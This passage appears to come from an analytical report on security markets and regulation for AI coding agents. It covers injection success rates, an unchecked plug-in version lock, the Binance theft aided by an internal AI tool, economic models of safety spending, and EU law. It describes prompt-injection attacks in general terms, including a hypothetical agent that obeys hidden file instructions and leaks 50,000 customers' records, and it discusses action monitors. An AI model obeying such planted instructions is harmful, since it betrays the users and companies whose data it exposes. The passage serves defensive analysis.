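A buyer who wants to know whether the model itself resists prompt injection will usually find a success rate, the share of attacks that worked in a test. This number is easy to misread because attackers can try again. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99^100).

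The number of attempts matters when reading a system card, a developer's published report on a model's tests and risks. On the Gray Swan test, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases. If the attempts were independent, each would have had about a 0.13% chance of success, and at least one of 100 attempts would succeed in about 13% of cases. For the older Opus 4.8, whose rate within 15 attempts was 5.5%, the same calculation gives about 31%.

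Real attempts aren't independent. Perhaps 2% of the test cases contained a weakness that any attacker would quickly find and the rest contained none, so the rate would stay at 2% however long the attackers continued. Or an attacker might learn from each refusal and do better than 13%. A buyer can't tell from one number which is closer to the truth, but could if the developer published results for one, 10 and 100 attempts.

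Even a low success rate can matter to a large employer. If 2,000 developers each encountered one attack a year, and each attack independently had that 0.13% chance of succeeding, at least one would succeed in about 93% of years. Limits on file or network access would still be useful.

### Scores from different tests

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google choose the tests in their own system cards, so a lower rate in one card may mean a safer model or an easier test. Even among Anthropic's figures, some measure the model, some a browser agent and some the second model that reviews actions in auto mode.

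To compare two companies' figures, a buyer would have to confirm that the attackers had the same number of attempts, could adapt their attacks, and faced the same additional defences. Results also depend heavily on the type of attack. Summarising tests on malicious skills in *ClawSentry*, Vaughan (2026) reports that leading models largely resisted obvious injections. When the instructions were harmful only in context, attacks on Codex succeeded about 40% of the time with both GPT-5.4 and the newer GPT-5.5.

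ClawSentry is a monitor that checks an agent's actions before they happen. It cut the success rate of attacks to 2.6% with GPT-5.4 and 8.4% with GPT-5.5. Attacks on the newer model succeeded more than three times as often, even though the two models were equally vulnerable without the monitor. A buyer would have to test the model and monitor together, and test them again whenever either changed.

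Attacks succeeded far more often in other tests. Vaughan (2026) reports in *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* that Yang and colleagues tried 2,826 malicious skill files, which succeeded about 96% of the time against Gemini CLI and 72 to 74% against Qwen Code. The 96% is not directly comparable with the 2.0% for Opus 5, because the attacker in Yang's test wrote a file that the agent treats as guidance for its work, which is a much better position than hiding a comment in a bug report.

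A buyer also needs to know how often agents encounter such files. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) cites a study by the security company Snyk that found at least one critical issue in 13.4% of the skills it examined. A later study of nearly 100,000 skills confirmed 157 as malicious, or about 0.16%. A company selling a scanner has reason to quote the higher figure, but that figure includes careless mistakes such as exposed passwords, so the two can both be right.

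Independent testers could run the same attacks on every product, as they did with browsers, but the products change quickly. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, said in NYU's *OpenClaw's an AI Sensation, But Its Security a Work in Progress* that AI companies have engineers working around the clock on new features, which makes it very hard for security researchers to keep up. A careful comparison could be out of date before a large company finished buying.

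### A lock that four agents didn't check

Buyers can test some protections themselves. A buyer's security team can check a sandbox by telling the agent to open a file outside the project or contact an unapproved address, then seeing whether the operating system blocks it. This short test won't find every way to escape the sandbox, but it will show if the sandbox is turned off.

Other protections look the same whether they work or not. Coding agents install plug-ins (packages of skills and connections to outside tools) from online marketplaces. A plug-in that was harmless when someone reviewed it could become malicious after an update, so a marketplace can lock it to the exact version that passed review.

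In September 2026 the security company AIR disclosed that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the locked version of a plug-in but never checked that the code they installed matched it. Someone who controlled the plug-in's repository could substitute other code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the reviewed version. Claude Code and Codex also updated plug-ins automatically by default, so the substituted code could reach people who had installed a harmless plug-in and done nothing since.

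AIR's *Plugin4Shell* points out that an organisation could review a plug-in, lock the approved version and still run different code. This was serious because plug-ins ran with all of the user's permissions. Red Hat (2026) had warned about this in August, adding that a plug-in can set off a chain of commands and scripts that the user never separately approved.

AIR sells its own plug-in marketplace and advertises that its customers were unaffected, so it had a reason to exaggerate the flaw. But Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their products in response. According to *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026), the repair took one line of code, so the effort required can't explain why four large companies had left it out. They apparently hadn't noticed, which fits Grigg's account of security markets, in which neither buyers nor sellers know how good the products are.

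That changed in June 2026, when AIR reported the flaw to the makers. Until the public disclosure on 17 September, the makers knew about it and most of their customers didn't, which is the information asymmetry Akerlof describes. Keeping a flaw quiet while companies repair it is normal and usually sensible, because publishing it earlier would help attackers. But a buyer who chose an agent in July couldn't have considered the flaw.

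After the disclosure, customers could compare the makers' responses. Anthropic and OpenAI had released fixes, Microsoft had not yet fixed Copilot, and Google said it would not repair Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. A buyer can learn something from how quickly a company repairs known flaws, even if nobody can count the unknown ones. One flaw is a small sample, however, and Google's decision not to repair a product it was retiring is weak evidence about the security of Antigravity, the product it directed users to.

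### Certificates for agents

A large customer could have found the plug-in flaw by trying to substitute a plug-in's code, but only if someone had suspected that the lock might not work. An assessor could do this kind of testing once for thousands of buyers. SOC 2 reports are poorly suited to this because they mostly cover a company's procedures. AIUC-1 is a newer certificate designed for AI agents.

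A company that wants an AIUC-1 certificate pays for its own assessment, which creates the same conflict of interest as with SOC 2. If several customers split the cost instead, that would remove much of the conflict, but each would be tempted to wait for the others to pay.

A buyer should also ask which version and settings of the agent the assessor tested, and whether anyone attacked it during the test. An assessor who only confirmed that Claude Code or Codex had a system for locking plug-ins would have passed either one before the fix. A customer who runs an agent with its sandbox off would likewise learn little from a certificate for the same agent with its sandbox on.

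### After the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 attackers stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI attributed the theft to a North Korean group, but North Korea denied the accusation. According to Binance's incident report, one of the company's own AI tools played a part in the attack.

According to Constantin's summary of the report in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026), the attack began in June, when an engineer downloaded a tampered developer tool. Binance detected the infection and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who the engineer's colleagues were. In September they invited another engineer to interviews for a job that didn't exist and sent a coding test containing malware.

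On 20 October the attackers used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of the systems of two developers who worked on Binance's wallets. They used the AI tool to gain access to a credential for deploying software, according to The Korea Herald's *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft* (2026). Nine days later the attackers ran a malicious script against the service that approves transfers. They emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes, then moved on to others.

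The AI tool was one of many steps in the Binance hack. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the tool was the only new element and that none of the other steps needed an AI model. The attack also relied on an overly broad permission for deploying software. Segal recommended running unfamiliar code in a disposable virtual machine, which costs nothing. But an engineer who is secretly looking for another job may not want to run a rival's coding test on a system the employer monitors.

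Binance pledged to cover its customers' losses, so it had a strong reason to prevent another theft. On 28 November its co-CEO, Yi He, said the exchange would tighten employees' access to sensitive information, after loosening some permissions during that year's push to adopt AI. EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* reports that Binance was also setting up sandboxes for company devices and had invited three outside security companies to audit it.

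Binance was responding to its own loss, and its changes mostly concern how it runs its systems. Other companies had less information to use when choosing products. The published accounts describe the AI tool as "internal" and don't name a supplier, so other companies couldn't penalize the supplier or check whether their own agents had the same weakness. After Code Red, by contrast, customers knew that the worm attacked Microsoft's web server, but few of them switched to another product.

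In *AI Threats Are Reshaping Where Companies Spend Their Cybersecurity Budgets*, Holmes reports that buyers at big companies have significantly raised their planned spending on products that monitor how employees use AI and products that use AI models to find vulnerabilities. This is the clearest sign of a wider change in demand. Holmes attributes the increase to the threat of AI hacking in general, so the Binance theft may have had little to do with it. Buyers can also change their plans before they sign a contract.

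If the companies spend the money, they will get better records of what their agents do and find more flaws in their code. But they can add both products without replacing the agents their developers already use, so agent makers that leave the sandbox off by default might not lose any sales.

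## Economic models of competition and safety spending

A company that makes AI agents may build a sandbox to avoid its own losses, even if lacking one wouldn't reduce its sales. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) shows that a company with this motive should keep spending on security until another dollar would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar.

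Suppose a company expects to lose $400,000 to break-ins if it does nothing, and spending z dollars cuts that loss to $400,000/(1 + z/100,000). The first dollar saves about $4. After $100,000 of spending, the expected loss is $200,000 and another dollar would save slightly less than $1, so the company stops and accepts the remaining loss. If the original expected loss had been $100,000 or less, even the first dollar wouldn't have paid for itself.

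This company spends a quarter of its original expected loss. Gordon and Loeb showed that, for two broad families of formulas for how spending reduces risk, the best amount never exceeds about 37% (1/e) of the expected loss. Mathematicians later extended the result to many other formulas, according to *Investing in Cybersecurity*, though for some formulas the best share can approach 100%.

The model counts only the company's own losses. If the same break-ins would also cost its customers $400,000, the best amount to spend for the company and its customers combined would be about $183,000. The extra $83,000 would prevent $117,000 of losses, but the company would still spend only $100,000. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, found that counting harm to others raises the best amount to spend by at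 most 37% of that harm.

Gordon and Loeb also exclude catastrophic losses and treat the chance of an attack as fixed, so attackers never move on to an easier target. They treat the size of the possible loss as fixed, although a company can change it by choosing how much access to give an agent. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (Choi, 2026) includes that choice for companies that can't yet limit what a capable system can reach. A better AI model earns such a company more but can do more damage if attackers take it over, so a company with a lot to lose may respond to a better model by using it less. This effect disappears if the company can restrict the AI to what each task needs, which suggests that a good sandbox could increase an agent's sales.

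### A model provider and its competing customers

Gordon and Loeb's company has no competitors. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models several competing firms that build products on one provider's AI model. One example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Events happen in this order:

1. The provider decides how many training examples to collect to make its model safer.
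2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how many safety examples of its own to add.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and prices adjust until customers buy it all.

The firms pay for accidents, through lost reputation or penalties, and the provider doesn't. Each unit a firm sells costs it a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β, plus what it pays the provider. The symbols, with values for the worked cases below, are:

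| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| M | Size of the market | 1,000,000 |
| m | Number of competing firms | 2 or 5 |
| γ | How similar the firms' products are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical) | 0.5 or 0.9 |
| a | A firm's cost per unit with a perfectly trained model | a + w = 0.5 |
| w | The provider's cost of running the model, per unit | a + w = 0.5 |
| b | Extra accident cost per unit without additional safety training | 0.01 |
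| β | How quickly accidents fall as training examples accumulate | 1 |
| λ | A firm's cost per training example | 1 |
| k | Examples the firm adds | The firm chooses |
| n | The provider's examples, plus 1 for the model's original safety | The provider chooses |
| ρ | How well the provider's examples transfer to the firm's task, between 0 and 1 | Not needed for the thresholds |

A firm gains from another example as long as it saves more than λ in accident costs. It therefore stops when its total, k + n^ρ, reaches a threshold:

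k_m = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

This is Gordon and Loeb's rule again, and Tsoy's accident formula has the same form as one of theirs. The new element is A, which measures how much a firm's profit rises when its cost per unit falls, and which depends on competition. If each firm sells Mq units, where q = (1 − a − w)/(2 + γ(m − 1)), then:

A = 2(2 + γ(m − 2))Mq / ((2 − γ)(2 + γ(m − 1)))

Tsoy finds the threshold that maximizes total industry profits by replacing A with A_ind = 2Mq/(2 + γ(m − 1)). To maximize market welfare, which is those profits plus consumers' gains from buying the products, Tsoy instead replaces A with A_mw = (3 + γ(m − 1))Mq/(2 + γ(m − 1)).

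### Two firms, then five

The formulas give these thresholds:

| Firms | γ | Units each firm sells | Firms' own choice | Best for industry profit | Best for market welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 200,000 | 46 | 40 | 53 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 125,000 | 38 | 25 | 40 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 89,000 | 37 | 18 | 32 |

In all three cases, firms invest more in safety than is best for the industry, because part of each firm's gain comes from its rivals. In the case of five firms with γ = 0.5, a firm that cuts its cost by 0.001 per unit sells more, and its profit rises by about 146. Its four rivals together lose about 83, so the industry gains only 63. Consumers gain another 94 from lower prices, so the level of safety investment that is best for market welfare is higher than the level that is best for the industry.

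Yet each firm invests less when it has more competitors. A training example costs the same however many units a firm sells, and each of the five firms has fewer sales over which to recover that cost. Together, the five firms also sell 625,000 units, compared with 400,000 for the two firms. The accident cost per unit is about 21% higher, so the total cost of accidents nearly doubles.

Economists had found both effects in other industries. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reviews research in which firms with similar products compete on safety, sometimes to excess, while lower sales per firm reduce the return on safety research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, however, warns that an AI company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious competitor. Tsoy's model can't be used to test that warning because safety training in it never delays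 a product or makes it less useful.

In the third case, firms invest too much even for market welfare as Tsoy's main model measures it (37 against a best level of 32), which leaves out harm to consumers that firms don't pay for. In an extension that includes this harm, the best level would be 44 if each example prevented as much harm to consumers as it saved the firm in accident costs, so firms would be investing too little. Firms no longer invest too much once the consumer harm that training can prevent exceeds about 35% of their own preventable accident costs. Harm to outsiders, such as people using software that a hijacked agent had altered, would count in the same way.

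Tsoy notes, however, that if training can't prevent most of the harm, making the product cheaper to supply increases sales and therefore accidents, so the best level of investment could even fall.

### Why the provider may spend too little

The provider's examples make the model safer for every firm, so the provider can often improve safety more cheaply than the firms can. It doesn't pay for accidents, but it can charge firms more for a safer model. However, it negotiates fees after spending on safety, so it gets only part of what the firms save.

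Suppose five firms with γ = 0.5 pay flat fees that give the provider half the gain from each deal. An example costs the provider 0.1 and a firm 1, and ρ is 0.5. The provider will collect about 156 examples, worth as much to each firm as 12.5 of its own. The industry would earn the most if the provider collected 625, worth 25 to each firm. The increase would cost the provider 47 and save the five firms 62.5 altogether. But its fee income would rise by only 31, so it won't collect the extra examples.

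The firms would be better off if they jointly paid the provider for the extra training. But each firm bargains alone and would benefit from the training even if only the others paid for it.

This underinvestment wastes money but doesn't make the products less safe, because each firm adds enough to reach its threshold of 38 whether the provider's contribution is worth 12.5 or 25. If the provider did so much that firms added nothing, safety would depend on the provider alone, and spending too little would make the products less safe.

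### Standards, fines and subsidies

In this case, a minimum standard for the finished products has no effect if it is below 38. A standard of 45 would make every firm reach 45, and the provider would never respond by investing less. But if the standard were too strict, firms might stop using AI because it was no longer profitable.

A standard requiring the provider to collect 625 examples would save the industry money, but firms would add fewer examples themselves and their products would be no safer. The products would become safer only if the provider had to collect more than about 1,460. A regulator that audits only the underlying model could therefore see it improve while the products people use become no safer.

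Fines increase b, the accident cost that training can reduce. Doubling b raises the firms' threshold from 38 to 54 but reduces their profits. Subsidies that halve λ raise the threshold equally without reducing profits, but somebody has to pay for them. Subsidising the provider would leave the threshold at 38, though it could pay for the training that the firms failed to buy jointly. The regulator could recover some of the money by taxing the firms.

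All of these results assume perfect enforcement, meaning that the regulator can measure how safe each product is and its fines are large enough that nobody cheats. The SOC 2 reports and the federal attestation form show how far real checks can fall short of that.

Tsoy also finds that moving part of the firms' existing liability to the provider changes fees but not safety, because the provider charges more to cover it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws on the economics of accident law to argue the opposite. It argues that if several parties can reduce a harm, exempting one of them from liability encourages that party to underinvest. Tsoy's result depends on the provider and each firm negotiating the fee and the firm's safety spending together, so it is less convincing if they can't observe or enforce that spending.

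### How a weak rule can reduce safety

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) found in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that a minimum safety standard for products can make them less safe. Their simplest model has one developer of a general-purpose AI model and one specialist that adapts it. The developer raises safety from zero to x at a cost of x², and the specialist adds y at a cost of y². Their revenue equals the final level of safety, x + y, and they agree how to split the revenue before either invests.

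With an equal split, each company adds 0.25, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Final safety is 0.5, and each earns 0.1875. Suppose a regulator then requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49. The developer can add nothing, knowing that the specialist will have to add the full 0.49. Final safety drops to 0.49, the developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the specialist's falls to about 0.005, which is still better than quitting.

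That drop is tiny, but a weaker standard can cause a larger one. With the same split, a standard of 0.38 would reduce safety to 0.38. At 0.37, the developer would earn more by contributing as before, so safety would stay at 0.5. Laufer and colleagues proved that some standard reduces safety in this simple model whatever the split, as long as both companies get a share.

They also found that if the regulator requires the developer to reach 0.5 and the specialist to reach 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than without regulation. The companies couldn't rely on a voluntary agreement to get the same result, because once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding only 0.25.

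Tsoy attributes the disagreement to Laufer and colleagues' quadratic costs and to their not modelling competition and bargaining directly. The most important difference is probably when the companies agree on payment. In Laufer and colleagues' model, they fix the revenue split before the developer invests. Once the standard determines final safety, the developer's work saves the specialist money but earns the developer nothing. In Tsoy's model, the companies set the fee after the investment, so a provider that makes compliance cheaper can charge for part of the saving.

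The two models also differ in how companies respond to each other. Without a standard, Laufer and colleagues' specialist adds the same 0.25 whatever the developer does, so any cut by the developer makes the product less safe. In Tsoy's model, firms make up for such a cut if they were already adding examples of their own.

### A coding tool built on another company's model

Several of Tsoy's assumptions fit Cursor before SpaceX bought it in 2026. Cursor built its tool on models from suppliers such as OpenAI, which writes in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it typically relies on custom contracts with large partners. Such contracts resemble Tsoy's assumption of separate bargaining with each firm. Customers could also switch to similar products, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Cursor price hikes push enterprises to Claude Code, and beyond* that some companies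 did.

The assumption that the seller pays for accidents also has some support. In October 2026 a malicious copy of the Claude Code extension appeared in Cursor's marketplace. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, the attack began with an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, a supplier, which had exposed it. Cursor still had to investigate and contact the affected customers.

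It is less clear whether the price is agreed before or after the provider improves its model. During a fixed-price contract, a provider that improves its model can't charge the tool maker more for it, much as in Laufer and colleagues' model. It can charge more when the contract comes up for renewal, as in Tsoy's model. A weak standard for coding tools is therefore more likely to backfire if contracts are long.

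Neither economic model covers a supplier that also competes with its customer. Anthropic supplied Cursor with AI models while selling Claude Code, so it had reason to make those models safer for its own customers, whatever Cursor paid. But protections that Anthropic built into Claude Code rather than the AI model did not protect Cursor's users unless Anthropic shared them.

Suppliers can also leave. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying models, with a proposed cutoff of 12 November 2026, because it didn't trust SpaceX to follow its terms. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that Cursor by then already offered Grok 4.5, built with SpaceX's own AI division. When one company owns both the tool maker and the model developer, it keeps the whole gain from a safer model, which should reduce the developer's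 underinvestment in safety.

The accidents in Tsoy's model also differ from attacks, because they become steadily rarer with more training data, whereas an attacker looks for whatever weakness remains. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, so the model has little bearing on a loss on the scale of the October 2026 theft from Binance.

Tsoy's firms also don't need customers to notice their spending, because safer products directly reduce the firms' own costs. In *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada model, clients bear some of the losses and can't observe how much a firm spends on security. Firms then spend too little, as expected in a lemons market. A minimum standard or a law that moves the losses from clients to firms corrects this. Coding tools seem closer to that model, because most customers can't judge a sandbox well and they bear much of the harm if it fails.

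A sandbox also differs from training data because a company can't build it one example at a time. Suppose a sandbox costs 150 to build and prevents losses of 0.001 per unit sold that training can't prevent. With two firms and γ = 0.5, each would gain 213 from a sandbox, which is more than it costs, so both would build one. With five firms, each would gain only 146, so none would build one, although each sandbox would add 156 to market welfare. If the sandbox code that Anthropic published cut the cost to 100, all five firms would build one, provided the sandboxes didn't block so much legitimate work that the firms lost customers.

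## Regulation, liability, audits and insurance for agents

The economic models in which firms invest heavily in safety assume that those firms pay for accidents. The makers of coding agents pay only if a customer, a court or a regulator forces them to. As of December 2026, the newest laws that could force them to pay are European, and some of the main provisions have not yet taken effect.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

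*Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for most software and connected hardware sold in the EU. Its preamble describes something close to a lemons market, in which security flaws are widespread and buyers lack the information to choose secure products.

The Act covers software that customers install, but usually not software that runs only on the seller's servers, according to European Commission guidance from July 2026, which the law firm Orrick summarises in *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The Act therefore covers the version of Claude Code that runs on a developer's machine, but probably not an agent that people use only through a website. It also covers server software if an installed product needs it to work and the product's maker is responsible for it. Claude Code can't work without Anthropic's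 model, so the service that runs the model is probably covered too. When Cursor uses another company's model, the service that runs that model probably isn't covered, although Cursor must take care that outside components don't weaken its product.

The requirements cover a free product if its maker uses it to sell something else. OpenClaw, the agent with the fewest restrictions, is an open-source project, so it would be exempt from the full requirements as long as nobody made money from it. A foundation or company that supports such a project has lighter duties, and regulators can't fine it for neglecting them. OpenClaw may therefore have the fewest legal obligations.

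Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market will have to meet its security requirements only after a "substantial modification". An update counts as one if it changes a product's purpose or significantly alters its risks, so coding agents, which often gain new abilities, may not stay exempt for long.

From that date, products must have "a secure by default configuration". The Act doesn't specify whether a coding agent needs a sandbox, so it is unclear whether Anthropic and GitHub could still leave theirs off by default. Anthropic could argue that auto mode already makes Claude Code's default secure, but a regulator could reply that OpenAI and Cursor turn their sandboxes on by default. According to Orrick, under the guidance a manufacturer can't cite its own risk tolerance, commercial strategy or costs to justify a risk.

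The Act also forbids selling products with "known exploitable vulnerabilities". Prompt injection is well known and may never have a complete fix, so the rule, read literally, could ban every coding agent. The guidance accepts that some risk will always remain, but if the available safeguards can't reduce it enough, the maker may have to change what the product does. For a coding agent, that would mean limiting what it can access, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre already advises.

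The Act's reporting rules already apply, even to older products. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and any vulnerability they know attackers are exploiting. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, they have 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a full notification. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. Manufacturers must also tell affected users.

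A repeat of the attack on Cline would probably qualify, because incidents that can put malicious code on users' machines count as severe. But the plug-in flaw that AIR reported to four companies in June would not have qualified unless one of them knew of an actual attack. The Act lets companies keep a flaw quiet while they repair it.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires much less of coding tools. The European Commission says in its FAQ that the Act has no separate category for agents, so they fall under its general rules for AI systems and models. When the Commission proposed the law, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would have no obligations. The strictest rules for permitted systems apply to "high-risk" uses in areas such as education and law enforcement, which don't include ordinary programming.

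An amendment postponed the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Delays in writing technical standards were one reason, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

The companies that develop the underlying models have more duties. They must document their models for the businesses that build on them, and developers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control. The EU's AI Office began enforcing these duties on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office can investigate, order changes and impose fines, but CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports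 that the Office has relied mainly on talks with companies and expects to continue them.

### Voluntary work in the United States

In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*. NIST asked developers and researchers which protections work, how to limit what an agent can access, and how widely companies follow existing security guidelines.

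*Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents widely agreed that security concerns were discouraging people from adopting agents. If so, sellers already have a commercial reason to improve security. But the respondents volunteered, so they may not be representative, and many developers have adopted coding agents regardless. Respondents also wanted the government to offer guidance, help companies share information and promote standards.

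In February NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity (*Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). Its guidelines will be voluntary, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* page.

Some American rules are binding. The White House dropped its government-wide attestation requirement, but each federal agency can still write security conditions into its own contracts. State laws such as California's require companies to notify people whose personal data they lose, though that duty falls mainly on the company that held the data.

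| Measure | Does it bind? | What it means for a coding agent's maker |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Yes, since 11 September 2026 | Report exploited flaws and severe incidents |
| Cyber Resilience Act, product security | Yes, from 11 December 2027 | Secure defaults, risk assessment, updates |
| Commission guidance on that Act | No | Shows how the Commission reads the law |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Yes, through national laws due by 9 December 2026 | Compensate individuals for certain kinds of damage |
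| AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes, enforced since 2 August 2026 | Duties for the model developer |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Seldom relevant to ordinary programming |
| NIST guidelines and standards | No | Advice that buyers may choose to require |
| Conditions in US agency contracts | Yes, for suppliers that sign | Whatever the agency asks for |

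### Who pays for a leak

Suppose a developer at an online shop in the EU asks a coding agent to try out some free software. One of the software's files contains hidden instructions, and the agent follows them and sends an attacker the names, addresses and orders of 50,000 customers. The leak costs the shop €2 million, and nobody can find the attacker.

The shop could first bring a claim under its contract with the agent's maker. It would have to show that the maker broke a promise, and software companies rarely promise that attacks will fail. The claim would be even weaker if the shop had switched the sandbox off. Software companies also commonly cap their liability, often at about a year's fees. If the shop pays €20 a month for each of 100 developers, such a cap would be €24,000, or 1.2% of its loss. A large bank might negotiate better terms.

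Product liability law wouldn't help the shop. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and a victim doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. But under the text published by the Council of the European Union, only people, not companies, can claim for harm they suffer themselves. The shop's customers are people, but a leak by itself wouldn't give them a claim, because the Directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for work.

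The customers would have a better claim if the agent had wiped their family photos. They would normally have to prove that the agent was defective and that the defect caused the damage. A court would presume the defect if the maker withheld relevant evidence, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. Once the Cyber Resilience Act fully applies, a victim could argue that an insecure default broke such a rule. The maker could try to show that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time, but that would be difficult for something as well known as prompt injection. If the model were defective, its developer could be liable too.

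These rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for countries to write the Directive into national law. The Directive does not affect contract or data protection claims.

Data protection law gives the customers their best claim, mainly against the shop. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the shop to protect the data because it decides how the data is used. The shop must normally notify the regulator of a breach within 72 hours, and customers can seek compensation for distress as well as financial loss. The agent's maker could share the liability if it processed the data for the shop and failed in its own duties. But if the agent sent the file directly from the developer's laptop to the attacker, the maker could argue that it never handled the data.

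The shop would therefore probably bear most of the cost. That is partly reasonable, because the shop could have kept real customer records off its developers' laptops. But the maker chose the default settings and knew more about their weaknesses. If the maker owes the shop at most €24,000, that liability gives it little reason to spend much on a better sandbox.

### Competition and reputation

The maker might still improve the sandbox to keep its customers. OpenAI and Cursor turned theirs on long before the Cyber Resilience Act required secure defaults, and Anthropic and OpenAI fixed the plug-in flaw before AIR made it public. Companies also know their products better than a regulator does and can change them within days.

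But the shop's loss would affect the maker's sales only if other buyers heard about it and could tell which product was safer. The International AI Safety Report warns that even a maker that knew its agent was unsafe might release it early for fear of a competitor. Suppose two companies share €100 million of sales, and releasing an agent without a month of testing costs a company €10 million in accidents. If both test, each earns €50 million, and if neither does, each earns €40 million. If only one tests, it earns €30 million, while the other takes €70 million in sales and keeps €60 million after accidents. Each company earns more by skipping the test, whatever the other does, so both skip it and earn €40 million instead of €50 million.

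Better information wouldn't solve this problem unless buyers cared enough about the testing to wait a month for it. Most risk management at AI companies is still voluntary, according to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), though 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

### Minimum standards

A law that required the month of testing would leave both companies €10 million better off. It would also protect customers who can't judge a sandbox, as well as people who never chose the product.

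Regulators have difficulty knowing what to require. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which regulators who act early may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for proof may leave people exposed to serious harm. Within ten months, Claude Code gained a sandbox and automatic review became the default for many subscribers, but the Commission's first full review of the Cyber Resilience Act isn't due until December 2030.

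The Act avoids some of this problem by setting goals instead of naming technologies. A rule that required approval prompts in 2025 would already look like a mistake, whereas "secure by default" can still apply when the best protection changes. The drawback is that a company may not know whether it has complied until a regulator or court decides.

Rules can also favour large companies. If risk assessments, testing and documentation cost €200,000 a year, that is 20 cents per user for a company with a million users and €200 per user for one with a thousand. The Act gives small companies some relief, for example by sparing them fines for missing the 24-hour reporting deadline. Exempting them entirely would be risky, because a small company's mistake can reach thousands of machines, as Cline's did.

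The most serious risk may be that compliance becomes mere paperwork. The Act lets many manufacturers assess their own products and explain in writing why a requirement doesn't apply. This resembles the American attestation form, except that European authorities can demand the documents and impose fines. Whether that improves products will depend on how often officials run their own tests on agents. A standard can also be too weak to help, and in one economic model a weak standard made products less safe.

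### Third-party audits

Outside auditors could do some of that testing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that independent experts check leading AI companies' safety and security claims using confidential information, such as the inner workings of models, training records and interviews with staff. Customers could then rely on the conclusions without seeing the companies' secrets.

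Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system. At the second, they see more confidential information and examine the whole company. The researchers recommend the first level for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit at either of the top two levels.

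An auditor with access to the code could have compared the promise of a locked plug-in with what the agents installed. That check goes beyond a SOC 2 report. But four companies' own engineers missed the same flaw, and an auditor with much more to check could have missed it too.

An audit can also go out of date within days. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change. If Anthropic replaced approval prompts with auto mode, for instance, a finding about the prompts would no longer apply. Automated checks would monitor for such changes between full audits.

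The audited company would usually pay, as it does for a SOC 2 report, so it could look for a lenient auditor. The proposed remedies include standard contract terms, disclosure of financial ties, and a supervisory body that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI systems, such as Apollo Research and METR, and might gain from more demand for audits, but the paper still identifies the main ways audits could turn into box-ticking.

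Companies also need a reason to accept an intrusive audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require such an audit before buying advanced AI, especially for health and defence. That requirement would apply to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but perhaps not to a small tool maker with no government customers.

### Insurance

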